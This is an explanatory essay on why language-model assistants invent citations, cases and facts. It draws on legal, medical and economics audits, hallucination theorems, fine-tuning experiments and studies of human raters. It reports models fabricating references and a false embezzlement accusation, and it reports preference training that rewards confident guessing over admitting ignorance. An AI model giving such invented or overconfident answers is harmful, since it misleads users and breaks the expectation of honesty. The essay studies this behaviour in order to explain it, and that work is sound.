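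GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on questions that falsely assumed a judge had dissented, but better on questions that falsely assumed a case had been overruled, so the newer model was not consistently better at correcting its user. Llama 2 accepted less than 3% of the false premises, but it often rejected them by claiming that the case or the judge did not exist, when both were real. The researchers scored these answers as successes.

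Some questions, such as what a case's central holding was, can't be checked against a database. For these, Dahl and colleagues asked each model the same question twice, with some randomness in its answers, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Its judgments agreed with those of two human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. On central holdings, GPT-4's own answers contradicted each other in 60% of Supreme Court cases and 83% of appeals cases, in samples of 100. Dahl and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds on the hallucination rate because a model can also repeat the same falsehood. But a contradiction only proves that at least one of the two answers is false, so the share of all answers that must be false is at least half as large, about 30% and 42%.

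Repeated falsehoods were common on the checkable questions. The researchers sampled ten more answers to each question, measured a model's confidence as the share that agreed with its main answer, and compared this with how often the main answer was right. All four models were overconfident, with an average gap of 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was wrong less often than GPT-3.5 but was less well calibrated. Asking these assistants the same question again is therefore a weak check, since they can repeat an invented answer.

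### Obscure topics

Models invented more when the topic was less familiar. For *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024) wrote prompts at three levels of detail for every topic in the *Journal of Economic Literature*'s subject classification. Overall, more than 30% of GPT-3.5's references and more than 20% of GPT-4's did not exist. On the narrowest prompts, only 57% of GPT-4's references were real, according to Buchanan's summary, *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations*.

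Linardon and colleagues chose their three disorders to test whether a topic's familiarity affects fabrication within one field. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, which has an enormous literature, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Narrowing the topic to digital treatments raised the rate for binge eating disorder from 17% to 46%, but the narrower review of body dysmorphic disorder had a lower rate than the broader one (24% against 32%). The researchers ran each prompt only once, so results for single reviews could easily change on a second attempt. The difference between depression and the other two disorders is more reliable, because it is based on 176 references and is much larger than chance would explain.

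In the finance audit, GPT-4o invented eight of ten references on cybersecurity in financial services and none on financial incentives. It invented an average of 30% of references on topics with mostly recent literature and 11% on older topics, but with only 15 topics, that difference could be due to chance.

Dahl and colleagues found the same pattern in law. All four models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Part of this gap comes from the questions, because a citation to the Supreme Court's own reports identifies the court that decided the case, while a district court citation leaves 94 possible courts. But prominence also mattered within the Supreme Court. For every model except Llama 2, hallucinations fell sharply among the tenth of cases most central to the network of later citations. The models did worst on the oldest and newest cases. One exception is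 that, among the appeals courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

A likely explanation is that obscure works and cases appear less often in the training text, so the model has less information about them. But a model that lacks information about a source can abstain instead of inventing one. Dahl and colleagues published abstention rates, which make it possible to separate lacking the information from inventing an answer. When they gave GPT-4 the name of a case and asked for its citation, without worked examples, the answers divided as follows (the share of correct answers is 100% minus the other two shares).

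| Court | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 28% | 62% | 10% |
| Courts of appeals | 2% | 73% | 25% |
| District courts | 0.4% | 61% | 39% |

GPT-4 abstained more often when it was less able to give the correct citation, but still far too rarely. On district court cases, it got almost none of the citations right, yet made one up three times out of five. Worked examples, which had removed its tendency to abstain on quotations, made it abstain more here, on 73% of district court citations. With the same examples, GPT-3.5's abstention rate fell from 30% to 5%. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 never abstained on this question, with or without examples.

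### Inventions that nobody requested

Most of these audits demanded references, but in Kohls v. Ellison, a challenge to Minnesota's law on deepfakes, GPT-4o apparently invented some without being asked for any. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and expert on AI, wrote a declaration for the state's attorney general with help from GPT-4o. Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) recounts that he had typed "[cite]" in his prompts as a reminder to add sources later, including an article he had written himself. GPT-4o filled in the placeholders, and Hancock didn't notice. The declaration cited two articles that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

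Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration on 10 January 2025. According to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025), she wrote that the expert's citation of fake sources "shatters his credibility with this court". The case shows that a model can insert an invented reference when the prompt does not insist on a minimum number, and that even an expert may overlook it. However, GPT-4o could reasonably have taken the placeholder as an instruction.

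None of the audits counted invented facts about people. The best-known incident began on 3 May 2023, when Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had filed in Washington state. According to ABA Journal, ChatGPT's answer accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit and the filing did not mention him, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. The published accounts do not establish which model wrote the answer, but ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both preference-tuned.

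Riehl did not publish the claim. He had unusually good reason to doubt it because he sat on the foundation's board, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia judge granted the company summary judgment on 19 May 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), her reasons included ChatGPT's warnings about inaccurate output and Riehl's admission that he had not believed the answer. The ruling concerned OpenAI's liability, and nobody disputed that the accusation was false.

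### What the rates leave out

The wording of an audit's prompt can lead a model to invent references. Walters and Wilder asked for at least five references, Linardon and colleagues for at least 20, and Erdem and colleagues for exactly ten. Chelli and colleagues tried each request with and without a minimum number and kept whichever version produced more references, which probably favoured padded lists. The models didn't always supply the references requested. GPT-3.5 cited fewer than five works in 12 of its 42 papers, GPT-4o gave only 17 references in one of its six reviews, and Bard returned nothing for one of the 11 medical topics. None of these audits compared its prompt with one that let the model leave out anything uncertain, so we can't tell from their rates how much invention such a prompt would have prevented.

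The 2023 audits also measured what the models could recall without searching the web, and Linardon and colleagues do not report whether GPT-4o could search. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) reports that when Buchanan's group put its old economics prompts to GPT-4o with web search turned on in April 2025, at least a third of the references were still not real. This does not show that search made things worse, because the older figures came from different models. A search tool helps only if the model uses it for each reference and copies the result correctly.

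Fabrication rates were much lower for prompts based on clinical guidelines in orthopaedics. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) were fabricated, and cites an earlier audit that found a rate of 7.9% for ChatGPT-4o mini. The two audits used different prompts, guidelines and browsing conditions, so the small difference in rates is not evidence of progress. GPT-4o mini is a smaller model than GPT-4o, yet its rate was less than half of GPT-4o's rates in finance and mental health, which shows how much the rate depends on the task.

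Newer assistants still invent references. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (2026) found that every chatbot except the medical tool OpenEvidence returned some. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references and estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in published work in 2025, measured against a baseline from before language models came into use. Like the count of court cases, this estimate shows that the problem persists, but not which kind of model is responsible.

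None of these audits tested the base model behind an assistant or a version saved after the imitation stage, so they can't separate the effects of the training stages. The drop in invented references from 55% with GPT-3.5 to 18% with GPT-4 doesn't separate them either, because OpenAI changed both the base model and the tuning. GPT-4 could have learned about more real works, become less likely to invent them, or both.

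## How invention arises before any human rating

An assistant learns to predict text, and then to imitate written examples, before anyone compares two of its answers. Either stage could teach it to invent facts and citations.

Next-word prediction teaches the form of a citation much better than its content. Every citation to the Federal Reporter gives the volume, series and page in the same order, so that order appears constantly in a base model's training data. The page on which a particular case begins appears only in text that cites that case, which is consistent with the errors in the Mata citations. The model can therefore predict with near certainty that a citation comes next, with very little information about which one.

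A model that hasn't learned a citation's page number still has to produce a next token. It gives every possible token a probability, and the software picks one based on those probabilities. If the probability is spread over hundreds of page numbers, the software picks one of them, and the result looks just like a page number the model had learned.

### Facts that appear only once

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala turned this intuition into a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any rule. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" makes a good prediction, but if the same model writes whole sentences of this sort, nearly all of them will be false. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic, however,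 so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to get sums wrong.

The main quantity in the theorem is the once-seen share, which is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training documents, $n$. Alan Turing devised this kind of estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a fifth of a naturalist's sightings are of species seen only once, then roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of new species. Similarly, the once-seen share estimates how much future text will state facts missing from the training data.

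Kalai and Vempala proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{once-seen share} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible hallucinations}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The last two terms are usually tiny, because there are far more ways to be wrong than right and the training sets are huge, which leaves miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Here, a text generator is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability occur about that often, on average, in real text.

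A calibrated model must invent some facts. Suppose a fifth of all statements about lunches concern lunches absent from the model's training data. A model that only repeated lunches from its training data would give that fifth no probability, so it would predict text poorly. A calibrated model has to give about a fifth of its probability to unseen lunches. It has no way to distinguish the ones that took place from the ones that didn't, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost all of that fifth is invention.

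The proof assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods and that each document states at most one fact. It also assumes that false statements greatly outnumber true ones and that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Clean training data makes the result more striking, because real data contains errors that a model can copy. The assumption about unseen statements is more doubtful. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model could learn the habit and invent less. A relaxed version of the theorem allows for some predictability but gives a weaker bound. *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis, notes that the bound also depends on a condition about how often unseen facts are mentioned. Without it, the error term grows with the training set until the bound guarantees nothing.

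The bound can't be made much stronger in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple procedure that memorises the training facts and mixes in random unseen statements. This procedure is almost perfectly calibrated and invents no more often than the share of training facts seen only once.

### Adding questions and abstention

The 2023 theorem is about a model that writes without a prompt and cannot abstain. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues added prompts and the option to abstain.

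The proof compares writing with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. In this test, half the items are true statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are picked at random from all the plausible false ones. Any language model can be used to take the test by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements, and as false otherwise.

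Suppose a model gives 20% of the true text a probability below that threshold but makes no mistakes about false statements. It gets 10% of the test wrong, because true statements are only half of it. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of its own output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, since each true statement there has a probability of at most $1/|E|$ and there are few true statements compared with false ones. So nearly 20% of what the model writes is false, which is twice its error rate on the test. The general result is

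$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The miscalibration $\delta$ is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

For arbitrary facts, this leads back to the once-seen share, which the 2025 paper calls the singleton rate. It is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by all $N$ training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

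$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{\min|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\min|E_c|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. 20 million are about people mentioned only once, and the other 80 million are about 8 million people mentioned ten times each. The singleton rate is 20% because it measures the share of statements, although 71% of the people appear only once. The second term subtracts about half a percentage point, since each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, and the third subtracts about 1.5 points. A calibrated model must therefore give a false birthday at least 18% of the time if users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. With only a million statements in the same proportions, the third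 term would be nearly 12 points and the guaranteed minimum would be less than 8%.

The singleton rate matters because it estimates how often a question will be about someone whose birthday never appeared in the training data. The errors don't have to involve the 20 million people mentioned once, since a model could memorise their birthdays.

For those people, the model could answer "I don't know", which counts as valid. But a calibrated model abstains only about as often as "I don't know" appears in its training text, which is rarely, because people who don't know someone's birthday seldom write that down. A model that abstained about every unfamiliar person would say "I don't know" far more often than that. It would avoid the bound only by having a large $\delta$, which next-word prediction penalises. Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ isn't zero, the model could lower its training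 loss by rescaling some of its probabilities.

This result doesn't make fabrication inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be a bad model of text. An assistant has to learn at a later stage to abstain more often than people do in its training text.

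It is harder to say how well the theorem describes real models. OpenAI found the base version of GPT-4 well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam, where it only had to choose among four letters. That result doesn't show that the model is calibrated when it writes freely, and Kalai and Vempala concede that their kind of calibration is computationally intractable to measure for many models.

### Why references don't quite fit

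People often illustrate this theory with invented references, but Kalai and Vempala say that their statistical bound probably doesn't explain them. Authors and publishers want their papers to be found, so even a paper that nobody cites is likely to appear on its author's CV, on a university website and in several indexes. If most references appear more than once in the training data, the bound does not force a model to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides article titles.

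Legal tests by Dahl and colleagues suggest that a model can fail to learn a fact even when it appears several times in the training text. GPT-4 gave the correct citation for only 28% of Supreme Court cases. Lawyers cite that court constantly, so many of these citations probably appeared several times in the training text of a model that size.

The 2025 argument can cover this case too, because it doesn't depend on why a model fails the validity test. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind" at the end of "She lost it and was completely out of", even with more data, because "She" is too far back. If a modern model can't store enough detail to tell real references from plausible fakes, the inequality implies that it will also write fakes. But the paper doesn't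 measure how often models fail to tell real references from fakes, so we can't use it to predict how often a base model would invent them.

### Galactica

Meta's Galactica, released in November 2022, is a useful comparison because its developers chose their training text for quality and used no human ratings. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) report in *Galactica* that they collected 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers, and trained on the corpus for about 4.25 passes. They trained five models, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it learns).

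In the model's training text, each citation consisted of the cited paper's title and an author's surname, enclosed in a pair of markers. A user could type some text and the opening marker, and the model would predict which paper belonged there. This format left the model little room to abstain, because a title always followed the opening marker in the training data.

Taylor and colleagues report that citation prediction improved smoothly with model size and did better than the search-based methods they compared it with. Identifying papers by title gave more accurate predictions than identifying them by code, but smaller models were more prone to hallucinate titles. The team attributed this to titles being ordinary text. A model can assemble a believable title from familiar phrases, as GPT-3.5 later did for articles in real journals.

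Accuracy also rose with model size in a test of 434 well-known equations. Given an equation's name, the smallest Galactica model wrote the equation correctly 0.5% of the time, and the four larger models did so 20.5%, 41.7%, 51.5% and 68.2% of the time, in order of size. All five learned from the same corpus, so equations missing from the data can't explain the smaller models' failures. Their limited capacity is the obvious explanation, and it probably applies to references as well.

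Meta also put a public demo online and withdrew it within days, after users showed that it invented papers and attributed some of them to real researchers. These individual examples can't establish a rate, but they show that a model could invent references without any training on human preferences, even when most of its training text was scientific papers.

Galactica isn't a completely pure base model, because its developers added about 0.4 billion tokens of tasks in prompt form to its training corpus, including questions with answers, summaries and some dialogue. They left instruction tuning, which would have made it more like an assistant, to later work. The task examples made up only 0.3% of the corpus, but they could have partly taught Galactica to always give an answer.

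### Learning to answer without knowing

During the imitation stage, a model learns from answers that people wrote using their own knowledge. John Schulman of OpenAI, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, argued in a 2023 talk at Berkeley that this teaches a model to make things up. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg set out the argument at length that April in a post titled *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. The post covers questions that a model must answer from memory and leaves out creative writing and tasks based on a supplied text.

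Suppose a training example pairs a factual question with the right answer. If the base model has already learned the fact, training strengthens the link between the question and that knowledge, as developers intend. If it hasn't, training still pushes it to produce the answer. The model may just memorise that answer, which does little harm. But developers want it to generalise from examples, and from this one it would learn to give specific answers without the knowledge behind them. Goldberg writes that "supervised training teaches the model to lie", though by the earlier definition this would be fabrication, since the model need not believe otherwise. Developers can't easily remove the harmful examples because they don't know which facts the base model has learned.

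When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it also cited this mismatch between what the demonstrator knows and what the model knows as one reason the assistant gave plausible but wrong answers.

Training on answers with citations can teach a model to invent them. *CS336 Lecture 15*, a set of notes on a Stanford course, describes OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations with long, detailed answers that often cite sources. One such answer might discuss economics and end with a reference to a real article. A model that already has the article in memory can learn to mention it when relevant, but one that doesn't can still reduce its training loss by learning that such answers end with an author, a title and a year. *CS336 Lecture 15* concludes that very accurate, expert answers can make a model less reliable, because they contain more information the model hasn't learned.

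Goldberg expected a similar problem when developers train one model on another's answers, which was a popular way to build cheap imitations of ChatGPT. Because the two models have learned different facts, the imitator would be trained to state facts it hasn't learned, and to decline questions it could have answered because the original declined them.

One reader objected in a comment that InstructGPT's published results showed less hallucination after the imitation stage than in the base model. But those results came from closed-domain tasks, which Goldberg explicitly excludes from the argument. The two may be compatible, since demonstrations may teach a model to keep to a document it is given but to guess when there is none.

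Another reader questioned whether the argument still holds if training can change all of a model's parameters. The model might then just learn the new facts, as it does in pretraining. Whether it does depends on how easily a model learns facts from demonstrations, which researchers have since tested.

### Training a model on facts it lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, began by testing which facts a base model could answer correctly. They used a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 and short questions generated from a database, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They asked each question in ten different prompts, and for each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, and as highly known if the most probable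 answer was right in all ten prompts, with two categories in between. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

They then trained copies of the model on equally large sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of these sets, both when training stopped at the best point (after five to ten passes through the data) and after 50 passes.

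| Facts in the training set | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, early stop | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known only | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known questions wrong, although it had answered them reliably before. Early stopping prevented most of this damage, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones and had learned only a few by then. In mixed sets, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference if training stopped early, but helped a lot if it continued.

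Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the results and estimated that learning a training set of only unknown facts would lower accuracy by about 8 percentage points, while learning one of only known facts would raise it by about 7. Learning unknown facts also reduced accuracy on kinds of question that weren't in the training data. For instance, learning unknown locations could make the model worse at naming founders. They took this as evidence that the model had learned a general pattern of giving answers that weren't based on its existing knowledge.

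Changing the unknown answers to "I don't know" greatly reduced the number of wrong answers. With a set that was half known and half unknown, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the relabelled set answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% and wrong ones from 57% to about 22%. The second model's accuracy on the questions it answered was the same after 50 passes, so the damage from long training had also largely disappeared.

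The main limits are that the experiment tested only one model and only short questions, with no long answers or references. It also measured something different from what Schulman and Goldberg argued, which is that a model learns to guess when it lacks the knowledge to answer. The fall in accuracy mostly shows a model giving wrong answers about facts it had previously learned. The ordinary model already answered every question, so its rate of abstention could not fall.

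This gap matters because there is another explanation for the loss of known facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown ones. It did not fall when the training set contained only known facts.

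Kaplan and colleagues then taught the model that made-up places were in real countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real cities by 39 points, while the codes reduced it by 4 points at most. In a separate test with 10,000 facts, partly realistic names fell in between. A habit of answering without knowledge would not explain the difference, since both kinds of place were new to the model. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names. Once the model has learned that Bergadena is in Greece, it may start to place Milan there too.

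This weakens Gekhman and colleagues' interpretation but doesn't refute Schulman and Goldberg. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before tuning, so they don't measure guessing about unfamiliar things. Interference might still contribute to false citations, since case names and article titles resemble one another, but that would need a separate test. In a more realistic run, with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and model-written answers, accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% before tuning to 79.5% at the end. A loss of that size could explain only a small part of the fabrication that audits found in finished assistants.

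### What a model says when it is unsure

A more direct test of the Schulman and Goldberg argument comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that if a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. The best blind guess is the single distribution of answers that minimises the total loss over all the unfamiliar examples:

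$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In imitation training, the solution is the mix of answers that the demonstrators gave to those questions. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this mix whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. They trained one copy on multiple-choice questions whose correct letters were evenly spread. For another copy, they arranged the data so that the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's answers moved towards an even spread over all four letters, and the second copy's towards an even split between B and C.

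Researchers trained three copies of a model on short trivia questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question. The second was trained on "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions and correct answers for the rest. The third was trained on "I don't know" equally often, but for randomly chosen questions. On unfamiliar test questions, the first copy gave more and more wrong answers, while the second increasingly abstained. The third abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. So the abstentions in training have to be attached to questions that the model itself can't answer, and including many of them isn't enough.

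This is close to what Schulman and Goldberg described. The first copy learned only from correct answers, as an assistant would from careful demonstrators, and it still guessed when it didn't know. If the demonstrations include citations to works the model doesn't know, it would presumably fall back on a typical citation. ChatGPT's inventions in Mata were somewhat better than blind guesses, since they fitted the requested topic and paired volumes with the right years. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar. They also trained each model for one narrow task, not as a general assistant.

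The same paper tested reinforcement learning with two reward schemes. In both, a correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong answer scored −3. Abstaining scored −3 in the first scheme and zero in the second. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess scores $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$ points on average. Guessing therefore beats abstaining in the first scheme whenever $p$ is above zero, but in the second only when $p$ is above 60%. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first scheme guessed more, and the one trained on the second abstained more. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach either habit, depending on the reward for abstaining.

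A reward model can also be wrong about unfamiliar material. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the reward model gave unfamiliar answers high scores, even false ones. When they were all false, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores.

This affected longer texts as well. The researchers trained models to write short biographies and plot summaries, and used an automatic fact-checker to label the reward models' training data. One reward model learned from GPT-3.5's answers, which contained facts it could not verify, and it overrated unfamiliar claims. The other learned from answers by the Llama 2 base model it was built on. Those answers were mostly wrong on unfamiliar topics, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims lower scores.

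| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47% | 45% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, reward model trained on the base model's own answers | 64% | 80% |

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy with both reward models, but much more with the suspicious one. In these experiments, an automatic checker had compared the claims with reference material, whereas the reward models behind ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat learned mainly from people's preferences between answers.

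### What this leaves for the ratings

An assistant could learn to invent from pretraining, imitation or both, so human ratings aren't needed to explain the tendency's origin. Ratings could still have removed the tendency, left it unchanged or strengthened it. Goldberg expected reinforcement learning to help, because made-up answers are usually wrong and would receive bad scores in the long run, but that works only if whoever gives the score notices that the answer is made up.

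Kang and colleagues' second scoring scheme gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a rater gives 2 points to an answer that seems correct, takes away 3 for one recognised as false, and gives zero for "I don't know". If the rater recognises a share $q$ of invented references, inventing one scores $2(1-q) - 3q = 2 - 5q$ points on average, which is better than abstaining when the rater catches fewer than 40% of the fakes. Real raters didn't use these numbers, and a rater who finds "I don't know" unhelpful would raise the threshold. The effect of preference training on fabrication therefore depends on how often raters checked what they read and how they judged answers that admitted ignorance.

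## What human raters rewarded and how the reward model passed it on

How carefully raters checked answers depended partly on their instructions and how much time they had. OpenAI has published some of its instructions for InstructGPT's raters, and Bloomberg obtained some of Google's for Bard.

### Instructions and deadlines

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's contractors to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. When they labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, as Ouyang and colleagues wrote, "this is what we really care about". Using that order in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, and the researchers worried that it might learn to refuse harmless ones.

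Under the final rules, an answer citing an invented court case should have lost almost every comparison. Raters could favour a less truthful answer only if it was much more helpful, slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as legal advice. But raters applied these rules to the finished model, so the rules didn't affect its training.

A rater who noticed that a case was fake would probably have called the answer unhelpful under either set of rules. The order of priorities matters more when the rater hasn't checked. A named case with a holding looks much more helpful than "I don't know of one", so a rater who puts helpfulness first has a good reason to choose it.

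Contractors who labelled training data agreed with each other about which answer was better 72.6% of the time. That is well above chance, but it isn't evidence that they were accurate, since two people who don't check the facts can easily prefer the same fabricated answer. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so there was usually no second opinion. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked, which should have kept some of the hardest legal and medical answers away from people who couldn't judge them.

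The instructions also told contractors to reward epistemic humility, a willingness to admit uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. This is evidence that human ratings don't always punish doubt. However, InstructGPT's answer about eating socks was also carefully qualified, and it still cited experts who don't exist, so a model can learn to express uncertainty and still invent details.

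Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported for Bloomberg that Google's guidelines did not require raters to perform "a rigorous fact check" when judging the helpfulness of Bard's answers. The guidelines still asked raters to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information, but only using what they already knew or a quick web search. One sample answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines acknowledged the error but called it "minor in the context of answering the question".

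That is a reasonable view of a short biography, but it would be a bad rule for references, which consist almost entirely of names, dates and numbers. Some tasks also had three-minute deadlines, which would give a rater nine seconds per reference in a review with 20 of them.

The raters worked for outside firms such as Appen and Accenture, some for as little as $14 an hour, and several told Alba they had minimal training. Google replied that some of them may have been rating tone or presentation instead of accuracy. It added that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and that it had other ways of promoting accuracy. If the ratings had no direct effect, Bard's guidelines are weaker evidence about training than InstructGPT's, which governed the comparisons used to train a reward model. But Google also said it collected the ratings to get more precise feedback for improving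 its models, so they presumably had some indirect influence.

Later raters of Google's AI had more time but still complained of pressure. The sociologist Antonio Casilli reposted a Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One rater told Bansal that her time limit had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Another had to judge whether answers were true and whether they cited accurate sources, so at least some of this work included checking references. In December 2024, Google stopped letting raters skip prompts for lack of expertise and told them to rate the parts they understood. Google again said that the ratings did not directly affect its models.

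### What human judges preferred

Instructions show what developers wanted, but raters may have followed them loosely. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested which errors lower a rating. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in each text. A second group scored the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

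Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the prompt lowered it much less. The people giving overall scores weren't told to look for errors, so they may have missed the false statements, or noticed them and not minded. Refusals are much easier to spot. Among the crowdworkers who marked errors, agreement (corrected for chance) was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual mistakes.

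The refusals in this study were answers like "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that". These differ slightly from an honest report that no source could be found, which a user might value more. But both leave the user without what they asked for, and a rater in a hurry may well treat them alike.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the tone of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then marked errors in 1,500 texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves. The table excludes refusals.

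| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked errors least often in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so asking raters to check facts doesn't guarantee that they will do it thoroughly. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so the differences within the last column could be partly due to chance, but the difference between the last two columns for assertive answers is too large for chance to explain.

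More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run either way, since people may also describe a good answer as assertive. They also found that Llama 2 Chat was more assertive than the other models at a given level of quality. They treat this as only preliminary evidence that preference training increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in many other ways.

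When crowdworkers had to look for specific errors before giving an overall score, the errors they found were more closely related to that score. This suggests that developers could make factual errors count for more by having raters look for them before scoring, provided that the raters find them.

None of these tests focused on references. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Some of those who saw citations got relevant search results, while others got irrelevant links taken from previous participants' questions.

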